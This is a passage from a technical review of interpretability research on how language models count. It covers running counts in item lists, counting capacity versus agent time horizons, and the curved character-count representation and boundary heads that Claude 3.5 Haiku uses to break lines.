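3. Add five more items and ask for the total.

A model will answer 31 if it continues from the transplanted count and 25 if it recounts the text. The answer matched the transplanted count exactly in 10 of 13 trials for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Writing a list's own vectors back into it changed nothing. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing only the last four items had no effect, so the running count is not stored only in the final item.

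This is good evidence that these three models keep a running count as they read and use it in their answers. For the other three, the evidence comes only from probes.

Barbero and colleagues found that long rows of one token produce nearly identical vectors. This may contribute to the failures, but it cannot be the whole cause, because the six models were right only 10% to 48% of the time when they had to count one item among distractors, at counts far below their capacities.

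### Whether counting capacity matters for long tasks

Dai and Fan hypothesize that counting tests an ability they call task modeling: keeping a running summary of a task, which changes at every step and is not recorded in any single token. An AI agent that works for hours might need such a summary, for example to draw a conclusion from all the experiments it has run. They do not claim that counting is necessary or sufficient for such work. In an earlier version, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, they used the measurement to ask whether models really follow rules.

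Their main evidence is a correlation with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software.

Across 24 models, the rank correlation between counting capacity and time horizon was 0.83. It was still 0.74 after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Two other benchmarks had similar correlations before this control, but those fell to 0.07 and 0.30. Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance match more likely, but the correlation with time horizon remained statistically significant after they corrected for this.

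It is less clear whether counting capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon. Adding it to the capability index raised the explained variance from 81% to 90% for companies left out of the fit. But when Dai and Fan resampled the models, the 95% interval for this gain ran from −24 to +30 percentage points.

Individual models also depart widely from the pattern. Claude Opus 4 has a capacity of 627 and a time horizon of 100 minutes, compared with 152 and 352 minutes for GPT-5.2. Over four releases of Claude Opus, the horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while the capacity stayed near 600. The comparison leaves out the later Opus models, which have much lower capacities and would be a strong test of the hypothesis. The horizons are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that correcting one mistake lowered the estimates for recent models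 by up to 20%.

Dai and Fan also tested the hypothesis more directly, by having models track four objects through a series of swaps. With reasoning off, models with a higher counting capacity tended to follow more swaps (the rank correlation was 0.66 across 22 models). Without the five Anthropic models, the correlation was 0.31, so the result may largely reflect differences between companies. Reasoning multiplied the number of swaps a model could follow by a median of 4.6 but barely changed counting capacity.

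The researchers transplanted vectors between two histories of swaps in Gemma 4, as they had between two lists. The model then gave the location from the donor history for 28% to 59% of the affected objects, compared with 13% to 39% when the researchers wrote back the original vectors. It still correctly reported what the text said about the first swap. When the model could reason, it reread the swaps and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 trials.

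That recovery points to a difficulty with the hypothesis, which Dai and Fan acknowledge. Agents keep written notes, and most real tasks have steps they can tell apart, so it is unclear why a limit on counting identical items should restrict agents. Dai and Fan raise the possibility that an agent has to take in all its notes at once at each step, and that the same limit applies there.

If counting and other tasks draw on one limited resource, doing both at once should shorten the list a model can count. In repeated scans, Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell to 67% of its usual value when it also had to follow a chain of links. Most other combinations had no clear effect beyond that of adding unrelated text to the prompt.

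### Counting a list and finding an item in it

A model can count the items in a list correctly and still be unable to find one by its position. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, gave models lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words, with three worked examples before each question. When answering directly, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters counted the items correctly 78% of the time, compared with 96% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 100% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

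The 9-billion-parameter model could also usually find an item in a 20-item list by counting from the start, with 83.9% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 16.1% when the position was given from the end. Larger models make such mistakes too. When asked for the second-to-last of four letters, Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong one 27% of the time.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model gives each item a running number as it reads. The last item's number is then the total, and the same numbers identify positions from the start. To find the third item from the end of a 20-item list, the model would have to compute 20 − 3 + 1 = 18 and then find item 18. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, but the transplant experiments support the idea that some models keep a running count.

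The high scores apply to short lists and to this way of asking. All the lists were much shorter than the median capacity of 50 that Dai and Fan measured. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* reports that, without worked examples, older Qwen models often gave a nearby even number when a list of 3 to 15 items had an odd length.

Training on position questions raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on a test of Python list expressions from 32.2% to 70.8%, and on the backward expressions from 17% to 71%. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3.6 35B, on position questions about 20-letter lists from 63% to 94%, but did little for the small models, which were limited to 256 reasoning tokens.

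The difference between counting and finding may also help explain why reasoning so rarely improves the count of identical items. When the items in a row are identical, a model that keeps a written tally can find its place only by position.

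## How Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line

Text with a fixed line width is common in training data, unlike long rows of identical items. Gurnee and colleagues list source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings as examples. They chose to study line breaking because they expect a model to have a clearer mechanism for a task it does often and well than for one that mainly interests researchers. Even very small models learn to break lines. When Michaud and colleagues earlier grouped the skills of a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters into clusters, line breaking was among the top 400.

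### The task and the data

The model has to infer the line width from the earlier lines. Each line break gives it two clues, because the last word on the line fit and the next word did not. In the Gettysburg Address example, the first break puts the width between 34 and 41 characters. The second line, "fathers brought forth on this continent,", has 40 characters, so the width must be 40 or 41. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how fully the model uses these clues.

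The researchers took varied prose, removed every line break and put new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for k from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width. By the third line, it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

Using many line widths makes it possible to probe separately for the characters so far and the characters remaining. At a single width, the two counts always add up to the same number, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With many widths, a token 42 characters into a line may have 8 characters left or 108.

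Even so, the researchers made little progress at first with probes and activation patching. They later concluded that they had been probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. It helped to first break the model's vectors down into features and then see which quantities those features tracked.

### Ten features along the line

To find the features, Gurnee and colleagues used a 10-million-feature crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. They averaged each feature's activity at each character count and found ten features whose activity rose and fell smoothly as the line grew longer.

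One of the paper's test prompts has a line width of 50 characters, and its unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Two features are active on "called", one with a range of roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other roughly 45 to 65. The second is active even though 42 is just below its range, so the edges of the ranges are not sharp.

At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strength indicates where the token lies between them. As the line grows, one weakens and the next strengthens. Features for higher counts also cover wider ranges, so the features locate a token more precisely near the start of a long line than near its end.

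Crosscoders of three sizes produced features with very similar ranges. The larger ones did not cut the line into more and smaller pieces, which suggests that the number ten reflects the model and not the size of the crosscoder. Some features depend on more than the character count. Three of them cover about 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at all line widths, another mainly in wide lines and the third mainly when the line is about to end.

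Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Each place cell covers one stretch of a straight track, much as each feature covers one stretch of the line. The features' ranges widen as the character count grows, which resembles how animals perceive larger numbers less precisely. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. It compares patterns of response and is not evidence that brains and language models compute positions in the same way.

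### From features to a curve

Overlapping features suggest, but do not prove, that the model's vectors change gradually as the character count increases. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that sparse features often represent a curve as scattered detectors, each responding to a small part of it, even when they reconstruct the vectors accurately.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore also looked at the vectors directly:

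1. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with that count. Averaging removes most of what is specific to particular words.
2. They applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. This method finds the direction along which the averages differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on.
3. They kept the first six directions, which account for 95% of the variance among the averages.

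In these six dimensions, the averages form a continuous twisting curve called the count manifold. The curve looks roughly like a helix in the first three dimensions and has a more complicated twist in the other three. When the researchers rebuilt the averages from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation.

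The 95% figure is for the average vectors. Vectors for individual tokens scatter around the curve, so two tokens at 42 characters have different vectors, even within the six dimensions.

### Why a linear probe cannot reveal the shape

The probe with an R² of 0.985 seems to suggest that the count lies along a straight line. But a linear probe only measures how far a vector extends in one direction, and it ignores everything else. Suppose the vector for count t were

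(cos t, sin t, t)

These points lie on a helix. A probe that gives the first two coordinates a weight of zero and the third a weight of one predicts the count with an R² of 1. Similarly, you can work out how many steps someone has climbed on a spiral staircase just from how high up they are.

A high R² is also compatible with errors large enough to matter for line breaking. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters.

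### Why not one dimension, or 150?

Representing the counts along a single direction, with each vector slightly longer than the last, would be simpler than using a curve but would separate them poorly. To keep neighbouring counts a fixed distance apart, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, but layer normalization rescales vectors to a standard length. If the counts lay on a ray from the origin, this would make them all identical. On a line that misses the origin, they would keep different directions, but these would all fit within 180 degrees. The 150 counts would then be at most 1.2 degrees apart on average, and less at the far ends of the line.

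An attention head also can't easily compare two quantities if each is stored as a single number. The head compares a query and a key by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. With one entry each, a count of 42 and a width of 50 would score 2,100, while the same count and a width of 150 would score 6,300, even though the end of the line is further away. With two dimensions, the model can place both quantities on a circle, where the score is the cosine of the angle between them and is largest when they match. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads use a more elaborate version of this comparison to detect the end of a line.

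At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction, at right angles to all the others. This would use 150 dimensions that the model also needs for other information. Small counting errors would also matter as much as large ones, since the vector for 42 would be as different from the vector for 43 as from the vector for 110.

A curve in a few dimensions avoids these problems. Its points can all be about the same distance from the origin, nearby counts have similar vectors, and the twists keep the vectors for distant counts apart. Such a curve would therefore be useful, but this doesn't show that training produced it for these reasons.

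### Ringing

Gurnee and colleagues measured the similarity between the average vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Nearby counts have similar vectors. As the distance between two counts grows, the similarity drops below zero and then rises above it again, because the curve lies in only a few dimensions. The researchers call this ringing, after the ripples that appear around a sharp peak in signal processing.

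This representation can be explained with a toy model of 150 points on a circle, which avoids the complication of end points. Each point should have a vector similar to those of its close neighbours and at right angles to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but the toy model has only five, so its vectors are the closest possible approximation.

Because every point has the same relation to its neighbours, the table of desired similarities consists of one narrow peak, shifted by one place in each row. Any such peak is a sum of waves around the circle, and the best approximation keeps the five strongest components. These are a constant, a sine and cosine that complete one cycle around the circle, and a sine and cosine that complete two. If the peak is very narrow, all five have nearly equal strength, and the similarity between points d places apart is about

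s(d) = [1 + 2 cos(2πd/150) + 2 cos(4πd/150)] / 5

| Places apart | Desired similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.20 |

A narrow peak needs fast waves to cancel the slow ones away from the centre. Without the fast waves, the peak gets wider and the slow waves remain visible as ripples. More dimensions would allow faster waves and a narrower peak.

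The researchers reproduced the pattern by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them showed two rings. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers had found in representations of colours, dates and years.

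The toy model fits Claude 3.5 Haiku fairly well. Waves account for at most 10% less of the variance in the count curve than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible. Some difference is expected because the toy model treats all counts alike, while Haiku's ranges widen as the count grows.

Ringing appears wherever many ordered values share a few dimensions, whether or not those values count text. Gurnee and colleagues also found it in the model's representations of row and column numbers in tables. They describe rippled curves as optimal, but this applies to the toy problem and doesn't establish whether training found the best possible curve for line breaking.

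### Removing and replacing the count

The evidence so far shows only that the curve exists. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the curve's main directions from the vectors at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break but changed little otherwise. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

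Removing directions can damage other information stored along them. The researchers think this is less likely here because nearly every token has a character count, so the directions are almost always in use. The small effect on other tokens supports their view.

The second test was more precise. In the prompt that ends with "also called", the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line, and it gives a line break a probability of 0.79. The researchers replaced the count of 42 with another count c by changing the vector a at "called" to

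a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average vectors for the two counts. They did this in three neighbouring early layers. They also changed the count at "also" to be six characters lower than the new count at "called", so that the two tokens did not contradict each other. Everything else about the two tokens, including which words they were, stayed the same.

Changing the vectors within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the removal test, because damage to an unrelated ability could explain a missing line break but wouldn't make the model's decision follow the substituted count. However, the substitution test used only one prompt, while the removal test covered many texts.

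### An estimate, not a tally

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a probe to choose among the 150 possible counts. After layer 1, its root mean square error was five characters. Some of this error may come from the probe, but the wide ranges of the features also suggest that the model has only an estimate of the count at this stage.

In the "aluminum" example, an error of two characters in the wrong direction would make the word seem to fit. The estimate improves in later layers. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity between neighbouring counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing gets stronger, as the toy model predicts for a curve with more bends.

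Line breaking also tolerates errors better than counting a list does. A model that reports 43 items in a list of 42 is wrong, but one whose character count is off by one still breaks the line correctly unless the next word fits, or fails to fit, by a single character. Good line breaking is therefore weak evidence that a model can count exactly.

### The same curve in open models

Because Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, outside researchers have looked for the curve in open models. *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), an unfinished draft from January, plots it for Llama 3.1 8B but states no findings. The finished work, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026), followed in February and compares models from five families.

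The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the line's character count. The table shows the layer whose probe did best. The last column gives the share of line breaks that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in the top three components | Correct line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
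| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | Not given |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 63.9–75.1% across the family |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7% across the family |

In most of these models, the average vectors form a smooth, ordered curve, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama and Gemma 2, Sinii and Balagansky also found features that are active only in part of the line, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters. GPT-2 is the exception, with a less coherent curve and poor line breaking. Even its largest version did much worse than the smaller Pythia 410M, so size alone does not explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data is the cause but did not test this.

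The open models differ from Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways. The probes are less accurate, the best layer is never one of the first two, and three dimensions are usually enough, compared with six for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These differences may come partly from the data, since Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths and Sinii and Balagansky used only one.

The probe did slightly better on Pythia 160M than on Pythia 410M, but the larger model got far more line breaks right, so a model with a better probe score isn't necessarily better at breaking lines. The line-breaking accuracy figures cover only the places where a line should end, so a model that predicted a break after every word would score 100%.

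Using a single width also makes one finding hard to interpret. In Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. The match could be a property of the models or a product of the analysis. As in the toy model, the strongest components of a smooth curve tend to be its slowest waves, and the slowest wave completes about one cycle over whatever range the researchers examine.

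Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested longer lines in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ideal helix with a period of 155 accounted for 69% of the variance across individual tokens at counts of 20 to 150, but only 18% at counts of 20 to 300. The curve does not make a second turn in the same three dimensions. The helix therefore describes the model's representation well in the range where researchers first saw it, but does not generalize to longer lines.

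Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on their models, so their results are correlational. Todd and colleagues did intervene on Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed the top three components at layer 5, the model's average error in placing a break in 150-character lines rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect. In a related task, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found similar curves for the lengths of strings in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Their evidence is not fully independent, because two of the three also worked on the original study.

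It is less clear that the helix itself matters. Todd and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to move its layer 5 vectors towards an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error over widths of up to 300 characters fell from 13.5 to 7.3. The error still fell to 8.4 when the target was evenly spaced points on a straight line, so most of the gain did not depend on the helix. Copying only the three improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so the training must also have improved something outside those coordinates.

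## How Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the count and decides to break the line

In the "aluminum" prompt, the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called" uses 42 of the 50 characters allowed. The next word needs ten, so it belongs on a new line. Gurnee and colleagues pair this prompt with one that mentions atomic number 50 instead of 13. The last line still has 42 characters, but the next word is now "tin", which fits.

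To find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku tells the two cases apart, they first drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that are active on one prompt and of how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others. It suggested three steps:

1. Features for the lengths of individual tokens combine into features for the current character count and for the width of the previous line.
2. The count and the width combine into features for the number of characters remaining.
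3. The characters remaining combine with features for the planned next word, and the result raises or lowers the probability of a line break.

The graph covers only one prompt, so the researchers then studied each step on many texts, using the model's weights and average vectors.

### Token lengths

For each token length from 1 to 14 characters, Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's embeddings over all tokens of that length. The averages lie roughly on a circle, with an extra oscillation in a third dimension, and these three dimensions account for 70% of the variance. The embeddings therefore contain information about token length before the first layer processes them.

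The researchers also found early features for short, medium and long tokens, with overlapping ranges. Some common tokens activate none of these, and the researchers suspect that such tokens have their own features that also encode length.

Length is an undemanding kind of sub-token information. A model can learn that "aluminum" has eight letters without learning which letters they are.

### Estimating the count

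The character count is a sum of token lengths, but attention heads compute averages. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that avoids this problem. It gives a fixed weight α to each token since the last line break and the rest of its attention to the line break itself. If the line break contributes nothing to the output and each token contributes its length ℓ, then after j tokens the output is

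αℓ₁ + αℓ₂ + … + αℓⱼ = α × (character count)

Suppose each word in the example is one token, as are "13" and the comma. Including spaces, the eight tokens have lengths of 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7, which add to 42. If α is 0.1, the head outputs 4.2 and the line break keeps 0.2 of the attention.

The line break has the same role here as the start token in the theoretical construction, but the attention weight on it falls by the same amount with each token, so neighbouring counts stay equally far apart. The head can only count until this weight reaches zero, which happens after ten tokens when α = 0.1.

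Haiku's real heads work more roughly. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the last line break. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to some maximum number. Call the length of the first phase s and the maximum r. The head's estimate depends on where its attention goes:

- If all of it goes to the line break, the line is still short, and the head's output corresponds to about 4s characters, because tokens average about four characters.
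- If none of it goes to the line break, the line has at least s + r tokens, and the output corresponds to about 4(s + r) characters.
- If the attention is divided, the output is a mixture of the two.

Each head then corrects its estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Attention heads are well suited to this correction because it requires an average length, not a total. In the example, multiplying eight tokens by four gives 32 characters. The tokens average 5.25 characters, for a total of 42, so the correction has to add ten.

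### One head in detail

Gurnee and colleagues describe a first-layer head, L0H1. It attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Its output points in the directions that the probes associate with certain counts, and the table lists those counts.

| What the head attends to | Counts it favours | Counts it suppresses |
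|---|---|---|
| Only the line break | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Only other tokens, before any correction | About 40 | None given |
| Short tokens (under 4 characters) | 10–35 | Above 40 |
| Long tokens (5 characters or more) | Above 40 | 10–35 |

When the head attends only to the line break, the line has at most about three tokens so far. Three tokens have about 15 characters on average and seldom reach 30. When the head no longer attends to the line break, the line has about eight tokens, or about 40 characters at roughly five per token, including spaces. The last two rows correct this default. When the head attends partly to the line break, its output lies between the two cases.

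At "called", the eighth token in our version of the example, L0H1 would be at or near its default of 40. The long tokens would push the estimate higher, towards the true count of 42. But the head would also have a default of 40 on the twenty-fifth token of a line, because once it stops attending to the line break, its output no longer reflects how far back the break is. Other heads attend to the line break for longer and so cover later parts of the line.

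### Combining the heads

Each important first-layer head writes its output almost along a single direction. The sum of these outputs can still be a curve, because different heads' outputs change at different points in the line. While one head's output is changing, the sum moves along that head's direction, and it turns when the next head's output starts to change instead.

The researchers estimated the count from the heads' outputs by finding which of the 150 count probes best matched those outputs. The estimates had an R² of 0.93 with five first-layer heads and 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical errors would be about 11 and 7.5 characters.

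The second layer improves the estimate of the count because its heads can use the first layer's estimate. Like the first-layer heads, they also use the lengths of the tokens they attend to. Their outputs are already curved, and adding them gives the count curve more bends, which separates neighbouring counts better.

The analysis leaves out the MLP blocks because attention heads affected the count representation about four times as much. The MLP blocks' effect is still not negligible, and the analysis does not explain it. There is also less causal evidence for the individual heads than for the count itself. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count by changing the combined vector, which does not test whether each head contributes in the way they describe.

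### Comparing the count with the line width

To calculate how much room is left, Haiku has to compare the 42 characters so far with the width of earlier lines. It stores that width at the line breaks, where dedicated features represent the number of characters since the previous break. The researchers' early attempts with probes failed partly because they had not expected to find the width only there.

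Attention heads called boundary heads compare the character count with the line width. The current token's query contains the count, and the key of an earlier line break contains the width. A boundary head gives that line break a high attention score when the count is slightly below the width.

A circle shows how this can work for every width. Place a count i at the angle θi and a width k at the angle θk, where θ is a small fixed angle. If the head rotates every count forward by ε steps, the match between the two is

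cos(θ(i + ε − k))

A head responds most strongly when k − i = ε, where k is the line width and i is the count. A head with ε = 8 therefore responds equally strongly to a count of 42 with a width of 50 and a count of 92 with a width of 100. The same rotation works in both cases, so the model doesn't need a separate head for each width.

Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found a similar shift. They compared the probe direction for each count with the probe direction for each width, before and after a boundary head's query and key projections. Before the projections, in the residual stream, each count best matched the equal width, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After them, each count best matched a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

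The head applies one matrix to all counts, so shifting them together requires a matrix that moves every point the same distance along the curve. Such a matrix exists for a curve built from sine and cosine waves, because rotating each pair of waves moves all the points together. For a curve with arbitrary bends, there may be no such matrix. This is one advantage of Haiku's nearly wave-like curve over other curves that would keep the counts equally distinct.

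The method also works for separators other than a single line break, such as double line breaks or vertical bars. The head's attention scores detect that the boundary is near, and its output carries information about which separator to use.

### Why one boundary head is not enough

A boundary head's response is strongest at a certain distance from the end of the line and weaker on either side, so two different distances can produce the same output. The head that the researchers label 0, for example, gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Haiku could not tell from this head alone whether "aluminum" fits.

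Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and their outputs change most over different ranges:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining over which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, but the three outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. Those two dimensions account for 92% of the variance in the average vectors for characters remaining. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that others would supply the curvature. Haiku has sets of about three such heads in several layers.

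Two interventions show that the model uses this result. Removing the two dimensions made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum prompt, replacing the vector for eight characters remaining with the average vector for another number changed the probability of a line break.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

The features that detect the boundary appear about a third of the way through the network. Their response doesn't depend on the length of the next word, so it is the same whether the word is "tin" or "aluminum". Later features combine the distance to the boundary with the length of the next word. Some are active only when the likely next word is too long for the line, and they raise the probability of a line break. Others are active only when the word just fits, and they lower that probability.

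In the attribution graph for "aluminum", a feature of the first kind influenced the prediction most. Its two largest inputs were features for the word "aluminum" and for the approaching boundary. Some of these late features also lower the probability of long words in general. This is useful if the model has chosen the wrong word or wrongly predicted a break, because whatever comes next on the line still has to fit.

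Gurnee and colleagues then examined the average vectors about 90% of the way through the network, for 1 to 15 characters remaining and next tokens of 1 to 15 characters. The residual stream adds the vectors for the two quantities together, but their directions are nearly at right angles, so each combination has its own position and a single plane can separate the words that fit from those that do not. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the model would have access only to their sum. It could not distinguish eight characters of room with a ten-character word, which requires a break, from ten characters of room with an eight-character word, which does not.

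When the researchers applied this plane to real text, it predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Given a randomly chosen position where a break belongs and another where it doesn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the plane uses only three dimensions, and others because Haiku predicts the wrong word. The score shows that the model's vectors contain the information in a form that is easy to read out. Unlike the tests on the count and the characters remaining, it does not show that moving a vector relative to the plane changes the decision.

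Haiku does not seem to use a more thorough method that is possible in principle, which is to give the line break all the probability of the words that are too long and leave the words that fit unchanged. The researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two distributions were quite different.

The count remains useful after the break. If a line ends with eight characters to spare, the next word should need more than eight, or it would have fitted on that line. Haiku has features for how much room was left when a line ended, which could help it rule out a short word such as "tin" at the start of the next line.

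### An illusion for the counting heads

If the counting heads measure length from the last line break, a token that draws their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a token by checking what else these heads do in ordinary text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the string @@. This string occurs in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program. In a diff, the text to be measured may begin after the @@ rather than at the line break.

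Inserting @@ into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line length, made the heads attend to the @@ as well as to the earlier line break. Haiku then no longer predicted the line break reliably.

An odd string might disrupt the prediction for other reasons, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with 180 two-character strings, half of which repeated a single character. Most strings moderately lowered the probability of a line break, but it usually remained the most likely next token. There was no clear difference between the effects of repeated and mixed characters. The few strings that caused substantial disruption were mostly found in code or used as separators: @@, >>, }}, ||, ;| and two strings containing backticks.

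The more attention a string drew away from the previous line break, the more it tended to lower the probability of a new one, as the proposed mechanism predicts. But code symbols might also affect that probability by changing what kind of text the model expects. Researchers could separate the two effects by restoring the heads' original attention while leaving the symbols in place, then checking whether the model predicts the line break again.

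Another experiment supports the counting explanation. The researchers asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting @@ into one of them could change the answer, regardless of the order of the choices. The effect disappeared when the text after the @@ was longer than the whole alternative, and Haiku then chose the alternative as the shorter one. You would expect this if the model measured the altered text from the @@ onwards.

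### What the account leaves unexplained

Haiku stores a line width at each line break, but Gurnee and colleagues do not know how it combines these widths. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. After lines of 49, 47 and 12 characters, where the last one ends a paragraph, the longest line would give a width of about 50, an unweighted average would give 36, and the weighted average would give even less. The heads that compute the width are partly different from those that count characters in the current line, probably because the current token is a line break.

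Results from another model suggest that this step matters for accuracy. Todd and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's average error of 13.5 characters rose to 32.9 when the text had only one to three earlier lines. Counting the characters in the current line should be no harder with fewer earlier lines, so the extra error probably comes from estimating the width. Training the model on line breaks reduced the error for these short texts to 6.8 characters.

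The researchers did not study how Haiku allows for uncertainty in its counts. The line width in the aluminum prompt is also uncertain. The two lines before the unfinished one have 49 and 47 characters, and adding the next word to the first would have brought it to 53, so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. At a width of 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would fit on the line. Haiku's probability of 0.79 for a line break may therefore reflect this uncertainty about the width as well as errors in its count.

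The plane compares the room left on the line with the length of the next token. When a long word spans several tokens, the first may fit even though the whole word does not. The model therefore has to know the length of the whole word before writing any of it, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this requires something beyond the mechanism they found. They also did not study cases with several plausible next words of different lengths, or documents whose line width changes.

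### Similar heads in other models

Dunefsky and colleagues found a related mechanism in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to write a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model nearly always hit targets of up to ten words exactly. For 24-word targets, its median error was less than four words.

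The token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, carries the target length. When the researchers replaced this token's vector with one from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, the model became much more likely to write the last word early. The replacement worked in layers 4 to 18 and had little effect in later layers, so they looked for heads in layer 18 that read from this token. Three heads read from it strongly, and their combined output grew as the sentence approached its target length. Like Haiku's boundary heads, each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end.

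The same heads respond when the model has to infer the target. In one test, the prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. The researchers replaced the vectors at the ends of the first two with vectors from strings of 10 to 24 characters, and the model predicted that the third string would end at about the substituted length. The three heads share one set of keys, which encode the target, but each has its own queries, which encode the current position. The keys and queries lie on matching curves with ringing, as in Haiku.

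Dunefsky and colleagues also searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled the end of a fixed-length sentence, and found them near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and lines of haiku. These selected examples suggest that line breaking is one use of a more general method for tracking the distance to a target, but they do not show that the model needs the heads in those places.

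It is less clear how common the rotation is. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) measured how much attention heads rearrange the average vectors for quantities such as the indentation level of Python code. On a scale where 0 means the pattern of distances between vectors is unchanged, the strongest head for indentation scored 0.80 in Qwen3 4B, but only 0.21 and 0.33 in two Gemma 2 models. The Qwen heads kept the indentation levels in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's strongest head scored 0.72, but the heads did not keep the numbers in order.

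A high score therefore doesn't show that a head computes anything useful with a quantity. Bassi and Tomar's score also measures changes to a single curve, whereas a boundary head has to line up two curves at an offset. Their results show that models differ in how they transform these curves, but don't show whether Gemma or Qwen has boundary heads.

### Does the mechanism help with explicit counting questions?

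Haiku decides between a word and a line break by comparing two internal quantities, so it never has to produce a number such as 42. To tell a user how many characters the line has, the model would also have to turn its internal count into a number token. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether it can do this.

The count may also be too imprecise for an exact answer. If its errors followed a bell curve with the same five-character spread as the early-layer probes' errors, rounding the estimate would give the exact count about 8% of the time. Haiku's accuracy could be higher, because later layers represent the count more precisely.

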